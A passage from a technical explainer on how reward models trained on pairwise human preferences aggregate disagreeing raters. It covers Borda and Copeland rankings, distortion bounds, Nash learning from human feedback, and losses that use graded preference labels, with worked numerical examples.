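This condition is plausible when raters broadly agree and their remaining differences are random. It fails when raters disagree more about some answers than others. For example, everyone gives medium summaries a value of 1, while the values for long ones range from 0 to 4. The values are also not independent, since nobody who loves long summaries loves short ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the orders can still agree when it fails.

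The Borda order can differ from the order by average utility even when a majority of raters prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three answers and perfectly consistent raters. The first answer has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. The second has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the other 10%. The third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority agrees with this order on every pair. But the first answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the second beats the first 40% of the time and the third 90% of the time. The second answer therefore has the highest Borda score, 0.65, against 0.60 for the first.

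The paper also trained a reward model on simulated labels to see whether it would follow the theory. Each answer was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer's value was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal chances, so the average value was still the number itself. The learned scores closely followed the Borda order instead of these averages. In the Borda order, an answer worth 0.9 on average ties with one that is always worth 0.4.

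With real text the difference may be smaller. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public dataset of chatbot conversations using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. A standard reward model trained on the pooled labels still ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as average utility, but a model trained with DPO did so for only 67.4%. The simulated users cared only about length, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the orders would differ for real raters.

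### Rankings that depend on what raters see

An answer's average utility doesn't depend on which other answers raters happen to compare it with, but its Borda score does. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally large groups of raters and three answers:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

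Y has the highest average utility, and raters with a β of 1 prefer it to X 50.2% of the time. But X beats Z 57% of the time, while Y beats Z only 52% of the time. If X and Y are equally common in the comparison distribution, Y ranks above X when Z makes up less than about 3.7% of it, and X ranks above Y when Z makes up more. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases. Collecting more labels would not prevent the switch, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

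Rater noise can also reverse the order, as it did with the two goldfish poems. If all three answers are equally common and β is 1, X ranks above Y. Halving β to 0.5 puts Y above X, which matches their order by average utility.

Adding a new answer can have the same effect. Y wins when X and Y are the only answers. Shirali and colleagues then add an answer that both groups value at 2 and neither likes best. X beats the new answer 86% of the time, but Y beats it only 63% of the time, so X overtakes Y. Voting theorists say such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

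None of this can happen if raters differ only in β and the conditions for single pairs hold: every β is positive and developers assign pairs at random. A better answer then does better against every competitor, whatever the comparison distribution. So when raters judge a question of fact by the same standard and make random mistakes, the choice of competitors does little harm to the ranking.

To see how often the comparison distribution could matter when people disagree, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and treated the answer options as competitors. For one question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The third of the four options had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average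 utility. Across all the surveys, some change to the comparison distribution could alter the Borda order in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, shifting 23% of the distribution from some options to others was enough to change the order.

The other 80% of questions kept the same Borda order under every distribution tried, so the order can depend on the distribution but usually doesn't. The study had to infer how much each group valued each option from the share of people who picked it. Survey options are also few and fixed, unlike the answers a language model can produce.

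### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, which unintentionally changes the comparison distribution. Suppose Z makes up 2% of the distribution in the example above, and a developer adds an equally common second wording of it. Z's share rises to nearly 4%, and X overtakes Y in the ranking.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicate answers. A method is robust in this sense if adding a sufficiently close copy of an existing answer hardly changes the existing scores and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

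Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original answers gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. When the researchers added near-copies of some answers to the training data, the highest average score went to descriptions about art. Both datasets were fairly large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers built this case, with simulated raters, to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common such near-copies are in practice.

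Their remedy gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. It represents each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison is weighted by the product of its two answers' weights. In one example, three answers sit at corners of a square, and one has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy joins it, the two have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, or 0.42 together, and the other answers' weights change only slightly. The scores then follow a Borda score that uses these weights instead of the original frequencies.

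Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if raters' values change smoothly across the space, and in the Paris experiment the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same. But someone still has to choose the space and the measure of distance. If two answers are close together because they share vocabulary, the method will treat them as partial duplicates even if one is right and the other wrong.

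### Taking a majority vote first

Developers who keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers lose the record of dissent. Halpern and colleagues point out that this also changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, because the fit then ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win.

In the example where the average utilities were 6, 2.8 and 2, the first answer wins both its contests and the second wins one. Copeland therefore puts the first answer on top, as average utility does, whereas Borda puts the second on top. Copeland also puts Y above X regardless of how frequent Z is, because Y wins both its contests. But it makes the problem worse in the summary example, because it counts medium's leads of 50.3% to 49.7% over short and long as clear victories.

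The pure Copeland rule requires enough raters on every pair to establish the majority in the whole population. With only a few, the result lies between Borda and Copeland. If 60% of the population prefers an answer, a majority of three randomly drawn raters will favour it 65% of the time, and a majority of five will favour it 68% of the time. In the example with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, majority votes of three raters still leave the second answer ahead, by 0.66 to 0.65. Majority votes of five put the first answer ahead, by 0.68 to 0.65. A developer might choose between three and five raters based on cost without realising that the choice can decide which answer wins.

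### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but real reward models calculate scores from features of the text. Changing one answer's score therefore changes the scores of others, which can reverse even a unanimous preference.

Suppose a reward model adds up points for jokes and emoji. Sixty per cent of raters value each joke at +10 and each emoji at −9, and the other 40% value each joke at −9 and each emoji at +10. All raters are perfectly consistent. They all prefer an answer with one joke and one emoji to the same answer with neither, because the pair is worth +1 to each of them.

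But suppose such pairs are rare. In half of the other comparisons, one answer has two extra jokes, and 60% of raters prefer it. In the other half, one answer has an extra emoji, and 40% prefer it. To match these shares, the score gap must be about 0.41 for two jokes, or 0.20 per joke, and −0.41 for an emoji. A joke and an emoji together score −0.20, so the model gives a higher score to the answer without them, which no rater prefers. The unanimous pairs would have to make up about 4% of the data to correct this.

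Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others about scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features. Under the standard loss and many alternatives, there are always some answers and raters for which the fit reverses a unanimous preference, even if the learner sees every rater's choice on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible models. An unrestricted fit never reverses a unanimous preference.

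The theorem shows that the Borda guarantee can fail even when the labels are as clear as possible, but not that deployed reward models often fail this way. Raters are rarely unanimous, and most developers train the features along with the final score.

More detailed features help, but they don't remove all the error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from answers the model can't distinguish, and the other from preferences that no single score can fit, such as the cycle among the three poems. As features become more detailed, the first part shrinks, but the second can grow because more cycles become visible. The same is true of DPO. In experiments on two sentence encoders and three datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With unlimited data and perfect training,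 extra detail could not make the best fit worse, because the model could give it no weight, so the way the models were trained probably explains part of this finding.

### Broad acceptability or blandness

Defenders of Borda usually argue that it rewards answers that many people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring a compromise that no group strongly objects to over an answer that a narrow majority backs. A company that offers one chatbot to millions of people might reasonably want that. Compression also prevents a small group from dictating the outcome through very strong preferences.

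The classic objection to the rule is that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The medium-length summary, for example, is the first choice of only a third of raters, and they prefer it only slightly. This might be a sensible compromise for news summaries, but it seems a worse one for poems, because a reader who wants a striking poem gains little from an inoffensive one.

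Borda doesn't always favour the cautious option, though. Suppose 55% of raters are sure that Cyril Ramaphosa is South Africa's president and 45% are sure that it is Jacob Zuma. As before, they value a right answer at 10, a wrong one at 0 and a link to the government's website at 6. The link has the highest average utility, 6 against 5.5 for naming Ramaphosa. But if raters are perfectly consistent, naming Ramaphosa has a Borda score of 0.55 and the link only 0.50. The bolder answer ranks first because the Borda score doesn't account for how much the 45% dislike what they believe to be a mistake. If the majority were wrong about who holds the office, the wrong name would rank first.

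Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z can help X overtake Y by picking Z whenever Y and Z appear together. Paid raters may have little interest in doing this, but users who want to influence a chatbot might do it.

Developers can use voting rules other than Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, Borda is essentially the only one that can work from pooled choice probabilities alone. But other kinds of rules, including Copeland, also work from these probabilities. A developer could therefore train a model to predict how raters would split on each pair, and choose the voting rule afterwards.

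## What the labels cannot reveal about average utility

When raters have different tastes and their labels are anonymous, no method can always find the answer with the highest average utility, however many labels are collected. Populations with different average utilities can produce the same choice probabilities, so a more sophisticated method than Borda or Copeland would have the same limitation.

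If every rater has a β of 1 and is indifferent between the two goldfish poems, half the labels favour A and the average utility gap (A minus B) is zero. If β is still 1 but 30% of raters prefer A by 4 and 70% prefer B by about 0.88, the share of labels for A is 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.293, which is also one half, but the average gap is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 0.88, or about +0.58. Swapping the two poems gives a third population with the same even split and an average gap of about −0.58. So a developer who sees an even split in a million labels can't tell whether A is better on average, worse or just as good.

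Halpern and colleagues state that, in general, choice probabilities reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility only if a rater's choice probability rises linearly with their gap. If a rater's chance of picking A were ½ + gap/10, the average chance would be ½ + (average gap)/10, and about 56% of labels in the second population would favour A. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 0.88 moves a rater's choice probability 0.21 away from one half, and a gap of 4 moves it 0.48, so a gap more than four times as large has only a little more than twice the effect on the vote.

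Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of turning raters' comparisons into scores can rank answers by average utility for every population. This holds even if every rater is perfectly consistent and there are unlimited comparisons of every pair.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that if raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, most labels for each pair favour the answer with the higher average utility. Their method therefore looks for scores that agree with as many labels as possible and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The symmetry assumption fails in the second population above, where the minority's gap is 3.4 above the average and the majority's is only 1.5 below it. A developer could not detect this failure from anonymous labels alone.

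Aouad and colleagues also say that, under a simplified model of answers, standard training instead recovers a weighted average of the raters' tastes, with less weight on raters whose choices are more predictable. As a rater becomes surer, this weight shrinks only about as fast as the strength of the preference grows, so the rater's influence levels off and doesn't vanish. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that training ignores the surest raters in the limit.

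### How much average utility a method can lose

If preferences can be arbitrarily strong, the loss in average utility can be arbitrarily large. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70% of users prefer one answer by 1 unit of utility and the other 30% prefer the other by some larger amount. Labels from the 70% alone give their answer 51% of the total, so it wins however strongly the other 30% prefer the alternative.

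Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore limit each rater's utility for an answer to between 0 and 1. They assume that all raters have the same β, that each makes one comparison, and that the number of raters grows without limit. They measure a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In the worst case, a method with a distortion of 2 achieves half the best achievable average utility.

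They prove that, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At a β of 5 this is about 2.5. The proof uses a population much like the one with the two poems. Suppose about 20% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With a β of 5, the labels then split evenly on every pair of answers, so they don't distinguish the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08. A method that has to pick one answer out of a thousand will almost certainly miss the special one and lose a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

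The table compares this limit with the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove for standard reward-model training. These figures assume no limit on how far the trained model can move from its starting point. The second column shows how often a rater would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one.

| β | Picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best possible distortion | Distortion of reward-model training |
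|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The same bounds apply to public leaderboards that rank language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each.

More consistent raters make the worst case worse because their choices carry less information about how strongly they feel. At a β of 1, a utility gap of 1 moves a rater's choice probability about nine times as far from one half as a gap of 0.1 does, which is close to the true ratio of ten. The larger gap moves the probability only four times as far at a β of 5, and only twice as far at a β of 10. Voting theorists usually study choices with no noise, and *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that without further structure even the best voting rules have a distortion that grows with the number of candidates.

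This does not mean that developers should look for careless raters, because the bounds assume unlimited labels. As β falls towards zero, each label carries less information, so a real project would need far more of them. Noise also helps only because the raters want different things. If they all judge a question of fact by the same standard, more consistent raters find the better answer sooner.

### When the model must stay near its starting point

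The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the worst case for reward-model training much worse. Gölz and colleagues set a fixed limit on how far the model can move, which they show is equivalent to choosing a suitable λ, and compare the trained model with the best model within the same limit.

Their example has three kinds of answer. Suppose β is 10. Nearly everyone values the first answer at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, but about one rater in 2,200 values the second at 1 and the others at 0. The third answer appears in the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as either of the others, so the scores of the first two depend almost entirely on how often they beat the third. The second beats it 0.050% of the time, because of the few raters who prefer the second, and the first beats it only 0.035% of the time. The second answer therefore gets a higher score than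 the first.

This would do no harm if the model could give the third answer, which has the highest score. But the starting model almost never gives it, and the distance limit keeps the trained model from giving it much more often. That leaves the first two answers, and training picks the second, whose average utility is 220 times lower. At a β of 5, the same construction lowers average utility by a factor of only 3. In general, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited at any β.

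Later work makes this result look less alarming. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study reward-model training with a cap on extreme scores. They trace the exponential growth to the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model gives. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times a measure of this mismatch. When raters compare answers drawn from the starting model, distortion grows only in proportion to β, so the method is within a constant factor of the best possible. The exponential growth is therefore mainly a concern for developers who reuse labels for answers that their own model would rarely give.

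### Nash learning as a game between two models

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a preference model, which predicts what share of raters would prefer one answer to another. Training then works like a game between two policies. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a language model gives each possible answer. Each policy produces an answer to the same prompt, and its payoff is the share of raters who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other policy's answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its policy. In practice, developers approximate this equilibrium by training a model against answers from its earlier versions.

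In the cycle of three poems, a model that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. The equilibrium is to give each poem a third of the time. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. Exact copies of an answer don't affect it, as Halpern and colleagues note, but slightly different copies can.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, and the proof is short. Both players have the same options, so an equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against any other allowed policy. One of those is the policy with the highest average utility, and a policy that wins half the time against it can't be too much worse. To see how much worse, take a β of 5. The slope of the curve in the middle and its height at the end imply that, for any rater and any answers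 x and y,

P(x over y) − ½ ≤ 1.25 × utility of x − 0.493 × utility of y.

We draw x from the equilibrium policy and y from the best policy, and average both sides over raters and answers. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times that of the equilibrium policy, which equals the limit that no method can beat.

Reward-model training has a weaker guarantee because the answer with the highest Borda score only has to do well against a typical competing answer, which may be poor. The proof for that case has to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor. The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any comparison distribution. It also holds when the distance from the starting model is limited, because the same limit applies to the opponent.

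However, Nash learning maximises the chance of winning against the strongest opponent rather than average utility, so even a narrow majority can decide its choice. In the original poem example, where the majority's gap is 1 instead of 0.88, B gets 51.7% of the labels, so Nash learning without a penalty makes the same mistake as the reward model and always gives B. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose each rater values their less preferred poem at 0, A's supporters value A at 1, and B's supporters value B at 0.25, which corresponds to a β of 4. A's average utility is then 0.30 and B's is 0.175. The ratio of 1.71 is within the guarantee of 2.07 but is still a considerable loss.

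### Can one rater's utility be added to another's?

All these results assume that people's utilities share a unit. Economists have argued about this since at least the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins denied that any observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. Supporters of average utility, including Aouad and colleagues, often cite John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It shows that if individuals and society all choose coherently among gambles, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged, so equal weights have no definite meaning without a common unit.

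In the distortion model, the shared β fixes the unit of utility. The poem example assumes that A's supporters have a gap of 4 and a β of 1. If they instead had a gap of 1 and a β of 4, they would give the same labels, but the average gap would fall from +0.5 to −0.4, and B would have the higher average utility. Assuming a common β therefore means assuming that people who choose more reliably also care more. Choices alone can't test this assumption, however often each rater repeats them.

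This problem affects pooled preferences but not pooled beliefs. If two raters each put the probability that Ramaphosa is president at 0.7, the number means the same thing for both. People can still make rough comparisons between preferences. Few would deny that a student who may miss a college grant has more at stake than one who finds a paragraph about grants dull. Such judgements can justify concern about large, obvious losses, but they are too rough to show whether A's lead over B in the poem example is real.

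Distortion needs a zero point as well as a unit, because it is a ratio. Suppose B's supporters value A at 0.75 and B at 1, instead of 0 and 0.25. Their choices stay the same, and A's lead in average utility is still 0.125. But the averages are now 0.825 for A and 0.70 for B, so the ratio falls from 1.71 to 1.18. Labels depend only on differences in utility, so they can't show which ratio is right.

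Even if raters' utilities are comparable, maximizing the average may be the wrong goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. One comparison per rater isn't enough to pursue equality either, because an even split is still ambiguous. Several comparisons per rater can help, under further assumptions.

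### What the loss looks like on real ratings

We can infer little about ordinary data from a worst-case bound, because the proofs use populations balanced to make the labels as uninformative as possible. When people in a group share a favourite answer, the loss can almost disappear. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that if a policy is allowed to give that favourite every time, and no fixed alternative can beat the policy within the group, then the policy comes close to the group's highest possible average utility.

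They also measured losses using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and trained policies that decided how often to serve each coffee. For each of six overlapping groups, such as people with children or people who work from home, they divided the average utility of the group's best fixed policy by the average utility the group received. Nash learning's average ratio for the worst-served group was 1.27 at a β of 4 and 1.28 with perfectly consistent raters. There is no theoretical guarantee for perfectly consistent raters, because the bound grows without limit as β does.

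Nash learning raised average utility for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. A high average can therefore hide losses that a developer would want to know about, even when those losses are far smaller than the worst case. Serving all four coffees equally often did better for the worst-served group, with a ratio of 1.12. Brodkey and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1.08 with a method that serves different coffees to different groups. The experiment kept every policy fairly close to equal shares, so none could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time, which probably helped keep the ratios low.

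The evidence for language models is less direct. Brodkey and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, play sixteen types of person and rate six answers to why the sky is blue. Nash learning had a ratio of 1.36 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.74 for giving all six answers equally often. Two of the six answers were factually wrong and few simulated raters liked them best, so part of the gain came from avoiding errors rather than balancing tastes.

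Aouad and colleagues tested standard reward-model training on simulated people modelled on real users. It ordered 12% of pairs differently from average utility, and their method reduced this to 8%. A wrongly ordered pair may be a near-tie or a serious mistake, so these percentages don't show how much utility the users would lose.

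## Labels that record how strong a preference is

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" could supply some of the information about average utility that plain labels lack. Developers commonly drop the grades before training, but some have used several methods to build them into the loss. These methods can rank answers differently even when they use the same grades.

Suppose five raters compare the two goldfish poems. Three say that B is slightly better, and two say that A is much better. Without the grades, A has two of the five votes and the pooled gap is log(2/3), or −0.41.

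### Margins and weights

Meta's Llama 2, a language model from 2023, used a margin. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the loss on each label as

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where m is a number that the developer sets by hand. Meta tried 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The chosen answer has to lead by m before its loss falls to the level that a tie would normally incur.

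The pooled gap has no simple formula when raters use several grades, but it is easy to work out which answer scores higher. Each label pulls the gap towards the answer it favours, and the strength of the pull is the slope of the label's loss. When the two answers have the same score, that slope is σ(m), which is 0.95 for a margin of 3, 0.73 for a margin of 1 and 0.5 for no margin. The answer with the larger total pull at that point ends up with the higher score.

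If "much better" has a margin of 3, A's supporters exert a total force of 2 × 0.95 ≈ 1.91 and B's exert 3 × 0.73 ≈ 2.19, so B still wins. The pooled gap is −0.40, almost the same as without the grades. Each label's force can't exceed 1, however large its margin, so one strong preference can never outweigh two "negligibly better" labels on the other side.

Margins have more effect on the size of the gap. If 60% of raters say that A is much better and 40% say that B is much better, plain labels give a gap of 0.41. Margins of 3 raise it to 2.32, the gap that plain labels would give if 91% of raters preferred A, so the loss can make strong disagreement look like broad agreement.

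Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm:

loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with m equal to 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". They compare this scaled loss to sampling the strongly preferred pairs repeatedly. A "much better" label has the same effect as three identical "slightly better" ones, so the earlier derivation for a single pair still works with weights in place of votes:

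pooled gap = log(total weight for A / total weight for B).

In the example, A has a weight of 6 and B has a weight of 3, so the pooled gap is log 2, or +0.69, in favor of A. When everyone uses the same grade, the weights cancel and the 60–40 split gives 0.41, as before.

The result depends on weights that nobody has measured. Weights of 1, 3 and 10 would also preserve the order of the grades, but they would raise the gap in the example to log(20/3), or 1.90.

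In HelpSteer2-Preference itself, Wang and colleagues merged each pair's ratings before applying the weights, so the weights had no effect on how disagreements between raters were resolved. Three to five people judged most pairs. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar ratings, averaged them and rounded the result. In the poem example, this would keep the three slight preferences for B and delete both strong preferences for A. The researchers also dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest ratings were still far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero.

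A standard measure of agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after these steps. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data, but the measure was bound to rise once they removed the disagreements. The weights in this dataset make some pairs matter more than others only when the reward model can't fit them all.

This could still help if slight preferences are less reliable. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points, and "slightly better" ratings account for 3.7 of those points. The order of the answers may have swayed raters who had no clear preference, although Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

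Meta went further with Llama 3, whose training treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded comparisons with weaker grades, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. In the example, that would remove all three of B's supporters.

### Grades read as probabilities

Another approach turns each grade into a soft label, a probability p that A is the better answer. One assignment that Afsharrad and colleagues give is 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four grades in favour of A, with the complements for B. The loss is

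loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap).

The slope of this loss is σ(gap) − p. The average slope across raters is zero when σ(gap) equals the mean of their soft labels, so the pooled gap is the log-odds of a linear pool. If "much better" corresponds to a soft label of 0.95, the two raters who prefer A have labels of 0.95 and the three who prefer B have labels of 0.25. The mean is 0.53 and the pooled gap is +0.12, which narrowly favors A.

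A developer could instead convert each soft label to log-odds and fit the gap to these values by least squares. The best fit is then the average of the log-odds, which is a logarithmic pool. In the example, this average is +0.52, or a probability of 0.63.

These pools resemble the market prices derived earlier. In the table, the five raters act as traders whose beliefs are 0.95, 0.95, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25.

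| Method | Pooled gap | As a probability | Traders who would produce the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | −0.41 | 0.40 | Risk-neutral, with equal fixed budgets |
| Scaled loss | +0.69 | 0.67 | Risk-neutral, with three times the budget for A's supporters |
| Soft labels | +0.12 | 0.53 | Logarithmic utility, with equal wealth |
| Average log-odds | +0.52 | 0.63 | Constant absolute risk aversion, with equal risk tolerance |

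This is a similarity between formulas, not a published theorem about reward models. The matches in the top two rows fail if anyone's belief lies between one half and the price. For example, a rater who gives A a probability of 0.6 picks A, but a risk-neutral trader with the same belief bets against A at a price of 0.67. The margin loss has no obvious counterpart among these markets.

In training, the developer settles the kind of average by choosing a loss, whatever the raters' attitude to risk.

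A soft label also needs a meaning. On a question of fact, it could be the rater's stated confidence that A is correct. On a question of taste, a label of 0.75 might mean that the rater slightly prefers A, that they would pick A three times out of four, or that they expect most people to pick it. Liu, Pan and colleagues choose the last meaning and suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would think the answer is better.

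Their theory assumes that graded labels average out to the population's choice probability. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, 60% of labels might favour A and 40% might be ties, which count as one half, so the average is still 80%. They prove that under this assumption graded labels have the same expected loss as plain ones. Grades therefore make the estimate of the same pooled gap more precise, without adding information about how strongly people feel.

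A rater who follows this guideline predicts what other people want. Someone who loves poem A but thinks three quarters of people would choose B should say that B is slightly better. The question then has a right answer, and the label records the rater's belief about it, even though the subject is taste.

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the method on small language models, using labels simulated from a larger reward model. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better answer higher. Replacing binary labels with five-level ones raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for another. The simulated labels satisfied the assumption by design, but labels from real raters reporting their own feelings might not.

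### Learning the scale from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all these methods require developers to pick numbers for the grades without a model of how raters use them. They propose ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories. It arranges the grades in a line from "B much better" to "A much better" and learns the thresholds that separate them:

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

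loss = −log P(grade).

The lowest grade has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one, so the corresponding terms are 0 and 1.

Differentiating this loss shows that each label pulls the gap towards A by an amount equal to the probability of a grade less favourable to A than the one recorded, minus the probability of a more favourable grade. The pooled gap is the value at which these pulls sum to zero.

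Suppose the learned thresholds imply that, for two equally good answers, 10% of labels would say "much better", 15% "better" and 20% "slightly better" on each side, with 10% ties. An "A much better" label then pulls the estimate towards A with a force of 0.90, because 90% of labels would be less favourable to A. A "B slightly better" label pulls it towards B with a force of only 0.30, because 55% of labels would be more favourable to A and 25% less favourable. In the poem example, the pooled gap is therefore +0.64, in A's favour. This is close to the scaled loss's result, but here the three-to-one ratio comes from how often raters use each grade.

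Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods using three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and two datasets of graded preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table shows each method's average score over the six combinations of model and dataset. RM-Bench is another test of whether reward models can identify the better answer.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
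| Margin loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal regression, same thresholds on both sides | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal regression, separate thresholds for each side | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Ordinal regression, penalty for every threshold on the wrong side | 75.3% | 60.7% |

Ordinal regression with the same thresholds on both sides had the best averages and came first in seven of the twelve individual comparisons. The other two versions of ordinal regression did no better on average than the margin or scaled loss, so modelling the grades as ordered categories doesn't seem to be enough alone to improve on those losses. The results don't include plain Bradley–Terry training.

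Wang and colleagues compared plain, margin and scaled-loss training on a 70-billion-parameter model. Plain and margin training both scored 91.5% on RewardBench, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When they started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, plain training scored 92.7%, margin training 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%. The scaled loss scored about a point higher than plain training both times.

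These benchmarks only check which answer gets the higher score, so they are a poor test of whether a model has learned how strong a preference is. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted the grades of 448 held-out pairs. The ordinal model was exactly right for 30% and within one grade for 73%. For the margin, scaled and soft-label models, they fitted thresholds after training, and the best figures were 16% exactly right and 49% within one grade. These results are better evidence than the benchmarks that grades can make the size of the gap between two scores informative.

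They also report that the ordinal model made 282 mistakes on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a plain model, and that its average score gap on those mistakes was 0.50 instead of 3.83. The gaps are harder to compare because a penalty keeps the ordinal model's thresholds small, which could also shrink its scores. A gap of 0.50 on its scale might mean as much as a larger gap on the plain model's scale.

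### Raters who use the ends of the scale

Now suppose that all five raters care equally about the poems, but A's two supporters say "much better" whenever they have a clear preference, while B's three supporters keep that phrase for extreme cases. The labels are the same as before, so the scaled loss again gives +0.69, although average utility now favours B by three to two. A developer can't tell from the grades which of the two situations produced them.

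Over many pairs, this gives more influence to raters who use the strong grades more readily. Suppose one rater says "much better" half the time, "better" 30% of the time and "slightly better" 20% of the time. Another feels just as strongly but uses those grades 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. With the scaled loss, the first rater's average weight is 2.3 and the second's is 1.5, which gives the first 53% more influence. With soft labels of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the first rater's labels are on average 27% farther from 0.5. With margins of 3, 2 and 1, the first rater's average pull at equal scores is 11% greater.

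The methods that respond most to real differences in strength are therefore also the most sensitive to differences in wording. Margins give expansive raters little extra influence, but margins also did not reflect the two strong preferences in the first version of the example.

Ordinal regression can compensate when all raters become more generous with "much better", because its thresholds can move. Afsharrad and colleagues imitated such errors by shifting labels by one grade and found little change on RewardBench, even when they shifted every label. But all the raters share one set of thresholds, so the method cannot correct for one rater using "much better" more freely than another, which would require a record of who gave each label.

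Even if all raters used the grade labels in the same way, every preference above a certain strength would still get the top grade, so grades reduce the compression of strong preferences but don't remove it.

### Agreement as a sign of strength

Since self-reported strength is unreliable, researchers have looked for other signs of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank*, from December 2025, compares three signals using MultiPref, the dataset in which four raters judged each pair. The signals are whether the rater called the preference clear or slight, how long the rater took, and how much the four raters agreed.

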